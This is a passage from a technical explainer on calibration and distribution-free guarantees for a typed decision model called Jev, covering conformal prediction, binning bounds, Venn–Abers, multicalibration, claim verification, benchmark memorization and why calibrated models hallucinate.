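One solution is to split the examples in half, choose the threshold on one half, and calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound on the other. The threshold is then fixed before the second half is used.

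Another repair, Learn then Test, uses all the examples for both steps. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses it to decide how vague a language model's claims should be, and describes it as a set of hypothesis tests. Each test starts by assuming that a candidate setting's error rate is too high, and the developer may use that setting only if the test rejects the assumption.

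One version tests the thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to loose:

1. Start with 0.99 and calculate the upper bound on the error rate.
2. If the bound is below 5%, move to 0.98 and repeat.
3. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Testing the thresholds in order removes the need for a further correction. The developer can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above 5% only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test. A 95% bound allows this at most 5% of the time, however many thresholds come later.

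Learn then Test's guarantee held in all 190 of Brom and Weigang's evaluations. They also tried a rule that starts at the loosest threshold and raises it until a statistical bound is met. This rule accepted more answers on average than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none, but it doesn't have the same guarantee, because each threshold it tries is another chance to meet the bound by luck.

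To meet the guarantee, the program may have to accept very few answers. Ding and colleagues used Learn then Test to decide when an open model could answer without written reasoning. With an error target of 5%, Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5% of 8,359 test decisions directly, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. The 4-billion-parameter version answered 6.5% directly. The 9-billion-parameter version answered none, which meets any error target because there are no direct answers to get wrong. The test error for another model, Qwen3.8-27B, slightly exceeded the loosest target, which is consistent with the theorem because it allows a small chance of failure.

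The guarantee also no longer applies when the population changes. When Brom and Weigang called Jev again on two new sets of about 3,000 items, the guarantees of the rules with statistical bounds held in only four of six cases, and Learn then Test was among the rules that failed. Ordinary typing errors were enough to violate a guarantee established on clean text. In exploratory runs, training a model on text with typing errors improved its accuracy on such text without reducing it on clean text.

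### Binning with a finite-sample bound

An error bound for a threshold applies to the accepted answers as a group. A developer who sorts tickets by urgency or calculates expected costs needs each probability to be close to the true frequency. Binning can guarantee this for yes-or-no questions.

The developer sorts the labelled examples by the model's probability and divides them into bins with equal numbers of examples. For each bin, they calculate the share of examples where the answer is yes. When the model returns a probability for a new case, the developer replaces it with the share for the bin it falls into.

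Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that this works for any model and any population, provided the new cases come from the same population as the examples. The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that in a bin with m examples, the chance that the observed share differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). Adding these limits over all the bins bounds the chance that any bin is off by more than ε.

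Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, give a sharper result. With n examples and B bins, the probability is at least 1 − α that every bin's share is within ε of the true one, where

ε = √[ ln(2B/α) / (2(n/B − 1)) ]

and n/B is rounded down. For a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives these figures:

| Labelled examples | Bins | Largest error in any bin |
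| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 2,900 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 0.06 |

Earlier proofs required one set of examples to draw the bin boundaries and another to calculate the shares. With ten bins, they required about 17,500 examples even for a weaker guarantee, which covers a randomly chosen case rather than every bin at once. Gupta and Ramdas show that splitting the examples is unnecessary, because once the boundaries are known, the examples inside a bin behave like fresh draws from that bin. The weaker guarantee then needs only 1,500 examples. On a dataset of credit card defaults, 500 were enough in practice.

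Fewer bins need fewer labels but carry less information. With a single bin, 150 examples are enough to reduce the error to 0.10, but every email gets the same probability.

Platt scaling and temperature scaling can't have a guarantee of this kind, however many labels the developer collects. Both apply a smooth curve that turns different inputs into different outputs. If a model returns a continuous range of values, nearly every value appears only once in the data, so the developer can't check them by counting. Gupta and colleagues prove that for some populations the error never shrinks towards zero. These methods may still work well when the true relationship is close to the curve, as it was for the crash reports, but the developer has to assume that it is.

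Jev rounds to two decimals, so its yes-or-no answers can take only about a hundred values. A developer could treat each value as its own bin and count its outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the true frequency to within 0.10 at every value would take about 380 examples per value, so ten wider bins are more practical.

Binning's guarantee can also hold after some changes in the population. Gupta and colleagues extend their bound to a new mix of texts by weighting each example by how much more or less common its text has become. The developer must know these changes, and each text must be as likely to be a yes as before. The bound widens quickly. If some texts become twice as common and others half as common, it becomes 16 times as wide, and restoring its original width takes 256 times as many labels. Molas's two companies don't meet the condition that each text stays as likely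 to be a yes if the same invoice is routine at one and fraudulent at the other.

### Two probabilities instead of one

Venn–Abers prediction uses isotonic regression, the correction that merges neighbouring groups whose observed shares are in the wrong order. It returns two probabilities for each case, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on a single label.

*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) describes the procedure for a model that is already trained. The developer adds the new case to the labelled examples as if its answer were no, fits the isotonic regression, and reads off the new case's probability, p₀. They then repeat this as if the answer were yes to get p₁.

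In the earlier example of isotonic regression, 14 of the 20 answers at a stated probability of 0.8 were right. To correct the probability for another answer at 0.8, the developer first counts it as wrong and then as right:

p₀ = 14/21 = 0.67

p₁ = 15/21 = 0.71

If there were only two earlier answers at that value and both were right, the pair would be 2/3 and 3/3. A single corrected value of 1.00 would not show how little evidence there was.

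*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) proves that one of the two probabilities, the one computed with the new case's true label, is perfectly calibrated. The proof adds the new case, with its true label, to the old cases and assumes that every ordering of them is equally likely. Isotonic regression sorts the cases into groups and gives each group a probability equal to its share of yeses. The new case is equally likely to be any member of its group, so its chance of being a yes is exactly that share.

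Nobody knows the true label at prediction time, so nobody knows which of the two numbers is calibrated. This matters little for a pair such as 0.67 and 0.71, but a lot for 0.67 and 1.00.

The guarantee also holds for uninformative models. Vovk and Petej mention a predictor that ignores its input. If 30 of 100 labelled emails are spam, it returns the probabilities 30/101 and 31/101 for every new email, and still satisfies the theorem. In their tests on nine datasets with six kinds of classifier, Venn–Abers prediction usually improved the classifier's probabilities and did better than ordinary isotonic regression.

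The method works on yes-or-no questions. For a Choice, a developer can apply it to the question of whether the top option is right. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) extends the method to predicting numbers. According to *Classification (Binary & Multiclass)*, a documentation page for Calibrated Explanations, a software package that offers the method, there is no guarantee if the data drift.

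### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of correcting the probabilities, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It requires the labelled examples and the new case to be exchangeable, which means their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are tickets taken at random from a single pile. Tickets labelled in May and a new one that arrives in December, after a product launch, are probably not exchangeable.

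With 99 labelled tickets and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. For each ticket, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right team. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest.
3. For a new ticket, keep every team whose own score is no higher than that value.

The 90 comes from 0.9 × (99 + 1). If the 90th smallest score is 0.82, the set contains every team with a probability of at least 0.18:

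| Billing | Technical | Account | Sales | Set returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Billing |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Billing, technical |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | All four |

This works because, if the tickets are exchangeable, the new ticket's score for its true team is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99 scores. It is in one of the first 90 places with probability 90/100, and in each of those cases the set contains the right team. Ties can only raise the probability.

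The argument does not depend on how good the model is, so the guarantee holds even for a model that fits the data very badly, though the prediction sets are then large (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

In Islam's test, Jev assigned the right intent a probability of exactly 0 for 6.2% of the bank messages, which gives those messages the highest possible score, 1. A set meant to contain the right intent 95% of the time would have to allow a score of 1, so it would contain all 77 intents for every message. With a target of 90%, the zeros would not cause this problem.

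Very small samples have the same effect. With eight examples and a target of 90%, the rule sets the cutoff at the ninth smallest score. There are only eight scores, so the only valid set is the full list.

### Why the coverage is an average

The 90% in conformal prediction is an average over everything that was random in the argument, including the choice of the 99 examples. A developer uses only one sample of 99, and the resulting coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A larger sample reduces this variation.

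The guarantee also holds only on average over new cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a doctor who tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure will probably fall. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. For example, if 4% of patients are under 25 and the ranges are right for 99% of the others, the overall figure is still about 95%.

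Nor does the coverage hold separately for each kind of answer. Suppose the model returns all four teams for 40% of tickets, and those sets always contain the right team. For the other 60% it returns a single team, which is right 83.3% of the time. The overall coverage is exactly as promised:

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.833 = 0.90

But a program can act alone only when the set contains one team, and it is wrong on one in six of those tickets. A developer who wants a guarantee about the answers the program acts on should use a threshold bound.

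If the groups that matter don't overlap, as when tickets are grouped by language, the developer can run the whole procedure separately for each group. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group gets its own guarantee but also needs its own labelled examples.

### Why there is no such guarantee for each individual input

Ideally, the developer would get an interval for the probability that this particular email is spam, given its text, and the interval would contain that probability 90% of the time for any population. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) proves that such an interval can't be informative unless the probability is near 0 or 1.

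If no email text ever appears twice, a developer can't tell two possible worlds apart from the data. In the first, every email has a 50% chance of being spam, and nothing in the text helps to narrow it down. In the second, each possible text is either certainly spam or certainly not, with the two kinds scattered in no pattern. Both worlds produce a long list of different texts with labels that look like coin tosses. The right probability in the second world is always 0 or 1, so a valid interval usually has to include 0 or 1. Since the developer can't rule out the second world, the interval has to do so in the first world as well.

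By Barber's theorem, if every email has a 50% chance of being spam, a valid 90% interval for that chance has an average length of at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a million more labels wouldn't lower that minimum, whereas 150 labels are enough to estimate the overall share of spam to within 0.10. If every email had a 1% chance of being spam, the minimum average length would be 0.05.

Barber and colleagues discuss the same problem for prediction sets. When the outcome is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, a guarantee for each patient leads to ranges of infinite average length.

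Barber and colleagues then ask whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if the 0.5% of patients not covered all fell in a single group of that size, the error rate there would be 5%. But prediction sets with 99.5% coverage are usually much too large to be useful, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. Requiring coverage in every group is too strong because it includes groups no one would think of naming, such as the patients for whom the method happens to be wrong.

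These results all depend on making no assumptions about the population. If similar texts have similar probabilities, a developer can learn about one email from others like it. This assumption is often reasonable, but the developer can't prove it from the labels. The results also don't apply to texts that keep recurring. If a thousand customers send the message "Where is my refund?", the developer can count how many of those tickets were urgent.

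### Guarantees for many overlapping groups

A developer can still get guarantees for groups named in advance. Barber and colleagues show this for prediction sets, provided the family of groups isn't too complicated. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced a similar guarantee for probabilities, which allows the groups to overlap. Among the cases in any listed group that get the same probability from the model, the share of yeses has to match that probability, up to a small tolerance.

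The basic algorithm looks for cases in the same group, with the same predicted probability, where that probability doesn't match the observed share. It changes their probability to the observed share, then repeats the search. For example, 1,000 emails might have a spam probability of 0.7, with 200 of them from known senders. If only 20% of those 200 are spam, the algorithm changes their probability to 0.2. It may then find that emails with attachments need a higher probability. Raising it also affects some emails from known senders, so the known-sender group may need another correction.

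The process can't go on forever, because every correction lowers the Brier score. Changing the 200 emails lowers the average over the 1,000 by

0.2 × (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.05

The Brier score starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. If the algorithm ignores gaps under 0.1 and groups that make up less than 1% of all cases, it must finish within 10,000 corrections.

Because the groups overlap, one labelled email can count towards many of them. The number of examples needed from each group also grows slowly as groups are added. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking one combination of group and probability to within 0.10 takes about 150 examples of that combination, and checking a thousand combinations at once takes about 500 examples of each. Fitting the corrections takes more examples than checking a finished model, because the algorithm reuses the same data and can start to fit chance variation.

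When an email comes from a known sender and has an attachment, its final probability is right on average across emails from known senders that were given the same probability, and also across emails with attachments that were given it. It may still be wrong on average for emails with both features, unless that combination is on the list of groups. This recovers much of what the impossibility results rule out, but the guarantee covers only groups that someone thought to list and that the software can recognise from the input.

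### When the outcomes arrive one at a time

All the guarantees described so far that are based on labelled examples fail if the world changes in an unknown way. Another line of work does not assume that new cases resemble old ones, but it requires someone to reveal the right answer after each prediction.

Oakes's result, described earlier, shows that for any fixed forecasting rule there is a world in which the rule is miscalibrated. An opponent who knows the rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who chooses at random between forecasts can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, provided the opponent has to set the weather before seeing the choice.

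A simple forecaster of this kind rounds its forecasts to steps of 0.1 and records how often it rains on the days given each forecast. Suppose it has rained too often on the days with a forecast of 0.6, and not often enough on the days with a forecast of 0.7. The forecaster chooses at random between the two. Rain would make the record for 0.6 worse and the record for 0.7 better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With suitable odds, the expected worsening and improvement almost cancel, whether or not it rains. A suitable pair always exists unless some step already has a perfect record, because it can't rain too rarely for a forecast of 0 or too often for a forecast of 1. Over time, the forecasts come to within about one step of the observed frequencies of rain.

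This forecaster uses only its own record, so it can become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. This is possible because calibration compares only averages. For the same reason, a constant forecast of a 30% chance of rain can be calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. A good calibration record, even over thousands of days, is therefore not proof of knowledge.

Adaptive conformal methods apply a similar idea to prediction sets. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès adjust the target after every case. Let α be the share of misses that the developer will accept, αₜ the level used for case t, and eₜ equal to 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if not. Then

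αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, every miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and every success raises it by 0.001. The level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at one end the sets contain everything and at the other they contain nothing. The ups and downs therefore have to balance, and they balance at one miss in ten. After 10,000 cases, the share of misses must be between about 9.1% and 10.9%, whatever the data did in the meantime.

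Ordinary conformal prediction has no such protection against a changing population, but the adaptive version guarantees only the long-run share of sets that contain the correct answer. It can miss many times in a row just after a change, then compensate with sets that are larger than necessary. A program that returned every option nine times out of ten, and an empty set the tenth time, would also be right 90% of the time.

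The need for feedback is a serious obstacle for typed decision models. Jev doesn't receive the outcomes of its decisions, so the developer has to build the adjustment outside it. A company usually learns which team was right for a ticket it sends to a person, but not always for one the program handled alone, and some outcomes are known only after months.

### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | Assumption | Labels needed | What follows for one answer |
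| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer is a listed option and the probabilities sum to 1 | The software works as designed | None | It has a valid form, but may be false |
| Option order doesn't matter (some designs) | The network treats all options alike by design | None | Reordering the list wouldn't change it |
| Error bound for a threshold | Independent draws from one population; threshold fixed in advance or chosen by Learn then Test | At least 59 accepted answers, all correct, for 95% accuracy | It belongs to a group with a limited error rate |
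| Binning | Independent draws from one population | 2,900 for ten bins with errors up to 0.10 | The share of yeses in its bin is close to the stated probability |
| Venn–Abers | Exchangeable examples | Any number; more labels usually narrow the gap | One of its two probabilities is calibrated, but nobody knows which |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable examples | At least 9 for 90% coverage; 99 or more is better | Its set comes from a method that is right 90% of the time on average |
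| An interval for each input's own probability | None about the population | No number is enough, unless the probability is near 0 or 1 | Nothing informative |
| Multicalibration | One population; groups named in advance | Hundreds for each group and probability | Its probability is about right on average in every listed group it belongs to |
| Sequential calibration | Random choice between forecasts; every outcome revealed | One per case, without end | Nothing; only the long-run record is guaranteed |
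| Adaptive conformal prediction | Every outcome revealed | One per case, without end | Nothing; only the long-run share of misses is guaranteed |

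## Factual questions with and without supplied evidence

A guarantee based on labelled examples covers only what the labels record. For a factual claim, the labels can record either whether a given text supports it or whether it is true.

### One claim, asked twice

Suppose a developer sends Jev the claim "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" in two requests, each with one Noul. In the first, the state also contains a passage from a travel guide, and the question is whether the passage supports the claim. In the second, the state contains only the claim, and the question is whether it is true.

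The first probability is that the guide supports the claim. If the guide confuses the opening with the start of digging and gives 1859, the right answer is no, even though the claim is true. The second probability depends on what the model learned in training, not on the guide.

It is easy to mix the two kinds of question by accident, by supplying a passage and then asking whether the claim is true. The model may follow the passage or its training, and the response doesn't show which. Sending the question again without the passage gives some indication. Brom and Weigang tried this with requests to a voice assistant and found that Jev returns a distribution even when the state is empty. Its choice then matched its choice on the full request in 27% to 29% of cases, against 20% expected by chance, so most of its decisions on the full requests came from the text. If the probability for a factual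 claim barely changes when the passage is removed, either the model relied on its training or the passage led it to about the same probability.

### From support to truth

Suppose Jev gives a probability of 0.95 that a passage supports a claim. The developer has checked the sources and knows that when they support a claim, it is true 90% of the time. The other 10% includes passages that have gone out of date. Of the claims that the sources don't support, 40% are true anyway. The probability that this claim is true is then

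0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.020 = 0.875

Other support probabilities give these results:

| Probability of support | Probability of truth |
| --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.00 | 0.40 |

The sources are 90% reliable, so even a perfect reader can't be more than 90% sure that a claim they support is true. A program that may act only on claims with at least a 95% chance of being true can never act on these sources, however high it sets its threshold for support.

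The calculation assumes that the 0.95 is calibrated for support and that the 90% holds among the claims that receive 0.95. The second assumption could easily fail, because passages that state a claim bluntly probably get the highest support probabilities, and an advertisement is often blunter than a careful review. A developer can check the second assumption by measuring how often the sources are right among the high-scoring claims.

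### Labels for support and labels for truth

To justify a guarantee about whether a passage supports a claim, the developer needs pairs of claims and passages from their own system, labelled by people who judge only from the passage. These people don't need to know the subject. A guarantee about whether a claim is true requires someone to check each claim against evidence independent of the passage.

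Jiang and colleagues calibrate their guarantee for deliberately vague claims on questions with known answers, so it applies to whether the claims are true. A threshold calibrated on labels of whether the evidence supports each claim limits only the share of unsupported claims, not false ones.

Two such bounds can be combined. Suppose one set of labels shows that at most 5% of accepted claims are unsupported, and another shows that at most 10% of the supported ones are false. Even if every unsupported claim is false, the share of false claims is at most

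1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

If each bound holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Checking the truth of accepted claims directly usually gives a tighter bound, but the developer has to repeat the checks after switching sources. Support labels may remain useful after the switch if the new passages are about as easy to read as the old ones.

### Checking claims against retrieved text

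In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up passages about a question and a text model writes an answer from them. A second model can then check whether the passages support each claim in the answer. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev 1.13.0 with GPT-6 Astra on 495 human-labelled claims, 45 from each of the 11 datasets in the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. The labels record whether a passage supports the claim, so a true claim counts as unsupported if its passage doesn't support it.

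| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims passed as supported | 46 of 198 (23.2%) | 28 of 198 (14.1%) |
| Share of passed claims that were supported | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

Jev and Astra had about the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. But Jev passed more unsupported claims, while Astra rejected more supported ones. Passing an unsupported claim is usually the worse mistake, because the user then sees a made-up claim that a checker has approved.

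The effect on truth depends on how reliable the sources are. With the invented reliabilities above, 82% of the claims that Jev passes would be true (0.841 × 0.90 + 0.159 × 0.40), compared with 84% for Astra. Raising the sources' reliability from 90% to 95% would add about four points for Jev, while replacing Jev with Astra, which costs 187 times as much, would add about two.

Jev's probabilities of support had an ECE of 0.099. The largest gap between predicted and actual support was near the bottom of the scale, where claims with an average probability of 0.05 were supported 29% of the time. Jev separated supported from unsupported claims well (AUROC 0.868), but its confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones less well (AUROC 0.722). Jev can rank claims well overall and still give a supported claim a probability of 0.05, which a program would read as a 95% confident no.

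The second AUROC is the one that matters when deciding which verdicts to send to a stronger model. Do Rosario and Atef sent Jev's less confident verdicts to Astra, and the combination reached 74.1% at about a third of Astra's cost. Sending the same share of claims at random did just as well, so the saving came from calling Astra less often. Jev's confidence was still informative at its highest levels. On the 35% of claims where Jev was most confident, it passed only 2.1% of the unsupported ones.

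*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* reports results on the benchmark's full test set of 29,320 claims. Jev's average balanced accuracy was 78.6%, higher than in the smaller study, but it ranged from 59.8% to 90.6% between datasets. The smaller study used different claims and question wording, and had only 45 claims per dataset. The ECE on the full test set was 0.128, worse than on many questions without supplied text. Having the evidence in the state therefore doesn't ensure calibrated probabilities, perhaps because people disagree about how much evidence a passage must contain to support a claim.

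Judging correctness without evidence seems to be harder. *Pinocchio* (2026) gives Jev a question and a text model's response, and asks whether the response is correct. Over 1,718 responses, the AUROC was 0.666 and the ECE was 0.133. The AUROC was highest on short factual questions (0.687 on SimpleQA) and lowest on problems that take several steps (0.574 on LiveBench). A model trained specifically to predict correctness reached an AUROC of 0.868 on the same responses.

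### When the answer has to come from training

The Suez Canal is known to have opened in 1869, so if a model gives that year a probability of 0.7, the uncertainty is the model's own. As with any calibration claim, we can only test whether 0.7 is right over a set of questions, and the result depends on which questions are in the set.

Suppose that 80% of the answers at 0.90 concern well-known facts and are right 97% of the time, while the other 20% concern obscure facts and are right 62% of the time:

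0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.62 = 0.90

The model is calibrated at 0.90 on this mix of questions. But if a company asks only about obscure facts, such as the parts of a discontinued machine, answers to which the model assigns 0.90 will be right 62% of the time.

Trick questions are another population, and a model may do better on them than expected. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) uses 150 puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Jev chose the right answer 99% of the time, compared with 38% for people. However, the people had to produce an answer, while Jev only had to check the listed ones. The puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Jev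 would handle a tempting false date, such as 1859 in the canal question, because nothing in that question shows that the date is wrong.

More labelled examples can't supply facts missing from the input. Brom and Weigang trained Laya on increasing numbers of labels to see how many it needed to match Jev. In most domains, between 250 and 8,000 were enough. On LIAR2, a dataset of fact-checked political statements, no number they tried was enough. They attribute this to how little information the input contains about the answer.

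### Knowledge or memorized exam questions

One encouraging result for Jev's calibration without supplied evidence comes from MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. According to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Jev answered 91.8% correctly, with an ECE of only 0.025. But the researchers noticed something odd when they separated the subjects that need a lot of calculation from the rest, and compared MMLU with C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark:

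| Accuracy | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, calculation-heavy | 94.3% | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| MMLU, other subjects | 91.3% | 83.0% | 69.8% |
| C-Eval, calculation-heavy | 81.4% | 74.4% | 46.2% |
| C-Eval, other subjects | 84.9% | 81.2% | 56.6% |

TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and Jev can't write out intermediate steps. Yet Jev, unlike either open model, did better on MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects than on the others. One explanation is that Jev saw the questions in training.

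The researchers tested two simple forms of memorization on those subjects. First, they moved every option to a different letter. A model that had memorized "the answer is C" would do worse, but Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. Then they showed only the subject and the options, without the question. A model that recognized the set of options could still pick the right one, but Jev's accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

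Neither test can detect whether a model memorized a question together with its answer, and the researchers still think exposure to the questions during training is the most plausible explanation. They suggest changing the numbers in the problems, since a model that had memorized the old answer would probably keep choosing it.

If Jev did memorize many of the questions, its low ECE on MMLU is weak evidence that it is well calibrated on new ones, because confident answers to memorized questions are nearly always right and equally confident answers to unfamiliar questions may not be. The C-Eval results are more reassuring because calculation was harder for Jev, as one would expect, and the ECE was even lower, at 0.014. But C-Eval is also public, so Jev may have seen some of its questions too.

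### Whether a model can tell what it doesn't know

*Beyond answer confidence* (Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, 2026) audits self-knowledge in a decision model. According to Brom and Weigang's summary, it found that calibration measured on familiar tasks does not reveal missing knowledge. A low ECE on exam questions is therefore no evidence that the model will spread out its probabilities when asked about something it never learned.

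*Jev in Medicine* (2026) tests the most direct remedy, listing "I don't know or cannot answer" as an option. It was the correct option for 162 questions, but Jev chose it for only 17 of them and picked a specific medical answer for 104. A hundred of the 162 questions were about an organ that doesn't exist. For those, Jev chose a specific answer 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times, which is at least defensible, and "I don't know" 10 times. Across all questions, Jev chose "I don't know" 18 times and was right in 17 of them.

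This weakness isn't specific to typed models. GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the same questions, even with reasoning. Neither model had been told that some questions might be unanswerable, and such a warning seems to matter a lot. In an earlier study that *Jev in Medicine* cites, adding one to the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to around 50%.

Jev is much better at detecting requests that fall outside a list of topics than at answering "I don't know" to factual questions. On CLINC150, it chose "out of scope" for 77.6% of the requests that fit none of the 150 intents, and it was right 94.1% of the times it chose that option. This is probably because the text of a request is enough to show that it fits no category, while answering "I don't know" to a factual question requires a model to assess whether it has the answer.

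*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) distinguishes questions that nobody can answer from questions with a settled answer that the model lacks. The second group includes questions about obscure facts, invented entities, events after the knowledge cutoff (the date when a model's training data end), and values withheld from a supplied document. A careful reader could notice only the last of these gaps from the document alone.

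A model's probabilities may help identify its wrong answers even when it rarely abstains. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Jev rarely used the option of handing a question to a stronger model, yet its top probability separated right from wrong answers on the benchmark tasks with an AUROC of 0.94. These tasks supplied the relevant text, though, so the result may not extend to facts that the model never learned.

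### Why a calibrated text model must state some falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) presents a theorem that seems to imply that calibration itself causes hallucination. The theorem concerns facts that follow no rule, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't work out such a fact from others, so if the training data don't contain it, the model can't distinguish it from the many false statements of the same kind.

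The argument starts with facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If half of the lunch posts report a fact that no other post mentions, about half of future posts will report facts that are not in the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which is based on the idea that a fact seen once could easily have been missed.

The theorem defines calibration differently, in terms of how often a model writes a statement. All the statements that a model writes with the same probability form a group, and the model is calibrated if each group turns up in real text as often as in the model's output. Since half of real lunch posts contain unseen facts, a calibrated model must write statements from the groups containing those facts at least half the time. But it can't distinguish the unseen facts from the far more numerous falsehoods in the same groups, so nearly everything it writes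 from them is false.

For n training documents with at most one fact each, the theorem gives this bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets:

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

The "share of facts seen once" is their number divided by n. With a million posts, half of them reporting one-off facts, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model must write false statements at least 49% of the time:

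0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.49

The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known articles, or about sums, which follow rules. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason why a model must make things up when it has a source document, because it could check its statements against the document. They don't think hallucination is inevitable either, since later training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated in this sense.

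### Whether the theorem applies to a list of options

With four options, there are only three falsehoods for every fact. The third term in the bound is then 300 × 1/3 = 100, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a separate result for multiple choice that doesn't require calibration. For questions with C options, one of them right, it states that

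error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × e

Here e is the lowest error rate any model in the same family can reach when it classifies answers as right or wrong, given equal shares of each. If no model in the family has any information about the questions, e is 1/2. With four options, the error is then at least 2 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.75, the rate expected from guessing.

In these results, "error" means the chance that a text model writes a wrong answer. For a typed decision model, it is the average probability assigned to the wrong options, which is not necessarily a fault. For example, if a developer asks for the birth month of someone who isn't in the training data, a good model gives each month a probability of about 1/12, which puts 11/12 on wrong months. Over many such people, each month is right about one time in twelve, so the model is calibrated in the sense that TypeSafe promises.

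At that point, no one has stated a falsehood. If the program reports the most probable month, it will be wrong 11 times in 12, but if it acts only on probabilities above 0.9, it will report nothing. Typed models therefore have the same limit on knowledge, but calibration doesn't conflict with avoiding falsehoods as long as the program can decline to answer. The theorem neither supports nor refutes Almeida's claim that Jev can't hallucinate.

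### What an "unknown" option would mean

Kalai and colleagues also extend the original theorem to questions where "I don't know" is a valid answer. If each question has many possible wrong answers, a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts is still at least roughly the share of training questions that received an answer other than "I don't know" exactly once. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is miscalibrated in their sense because it gives that answer more often than it appears in the training data.

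A typed model has a similar problem. Suppose the developer adds "unknown" to the options 1859, 1869 and 1879 for the canal. The canal opened in 1869, so "unknown" is never the correct year. If the training labels always give the correct year, any probability the model puts on "unknown" lowers its score under the log rule, and training will push that probability towards zero. The developer could instead use "unknown" as the label whenever the model lacks the fact, but then the right label would change with each new version of the model.

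Common tests also discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model that earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else should always guess. They propose giving 0 points for "I don't know" and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence target stated in the question. A model whose answer has probability p of being right should then answer only if

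p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing pays off only above 90% confidence.

A developer who uses a typed model can apply the same rule in code by accepting the top option only when its probability exceeds t. This makes an "unknown" option unnecessary for facts like the canal's opening date. The option is more useful when the model reads a document that may not contain the answer, because "not stated in the document" can then be a correct label. For closed-book questions, the rule needs probabilities that are calibrated on the kind of facts users will ask about, so the developer has to test calibration on obscure facts if users need those.

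## Questions whose answers depend on the date

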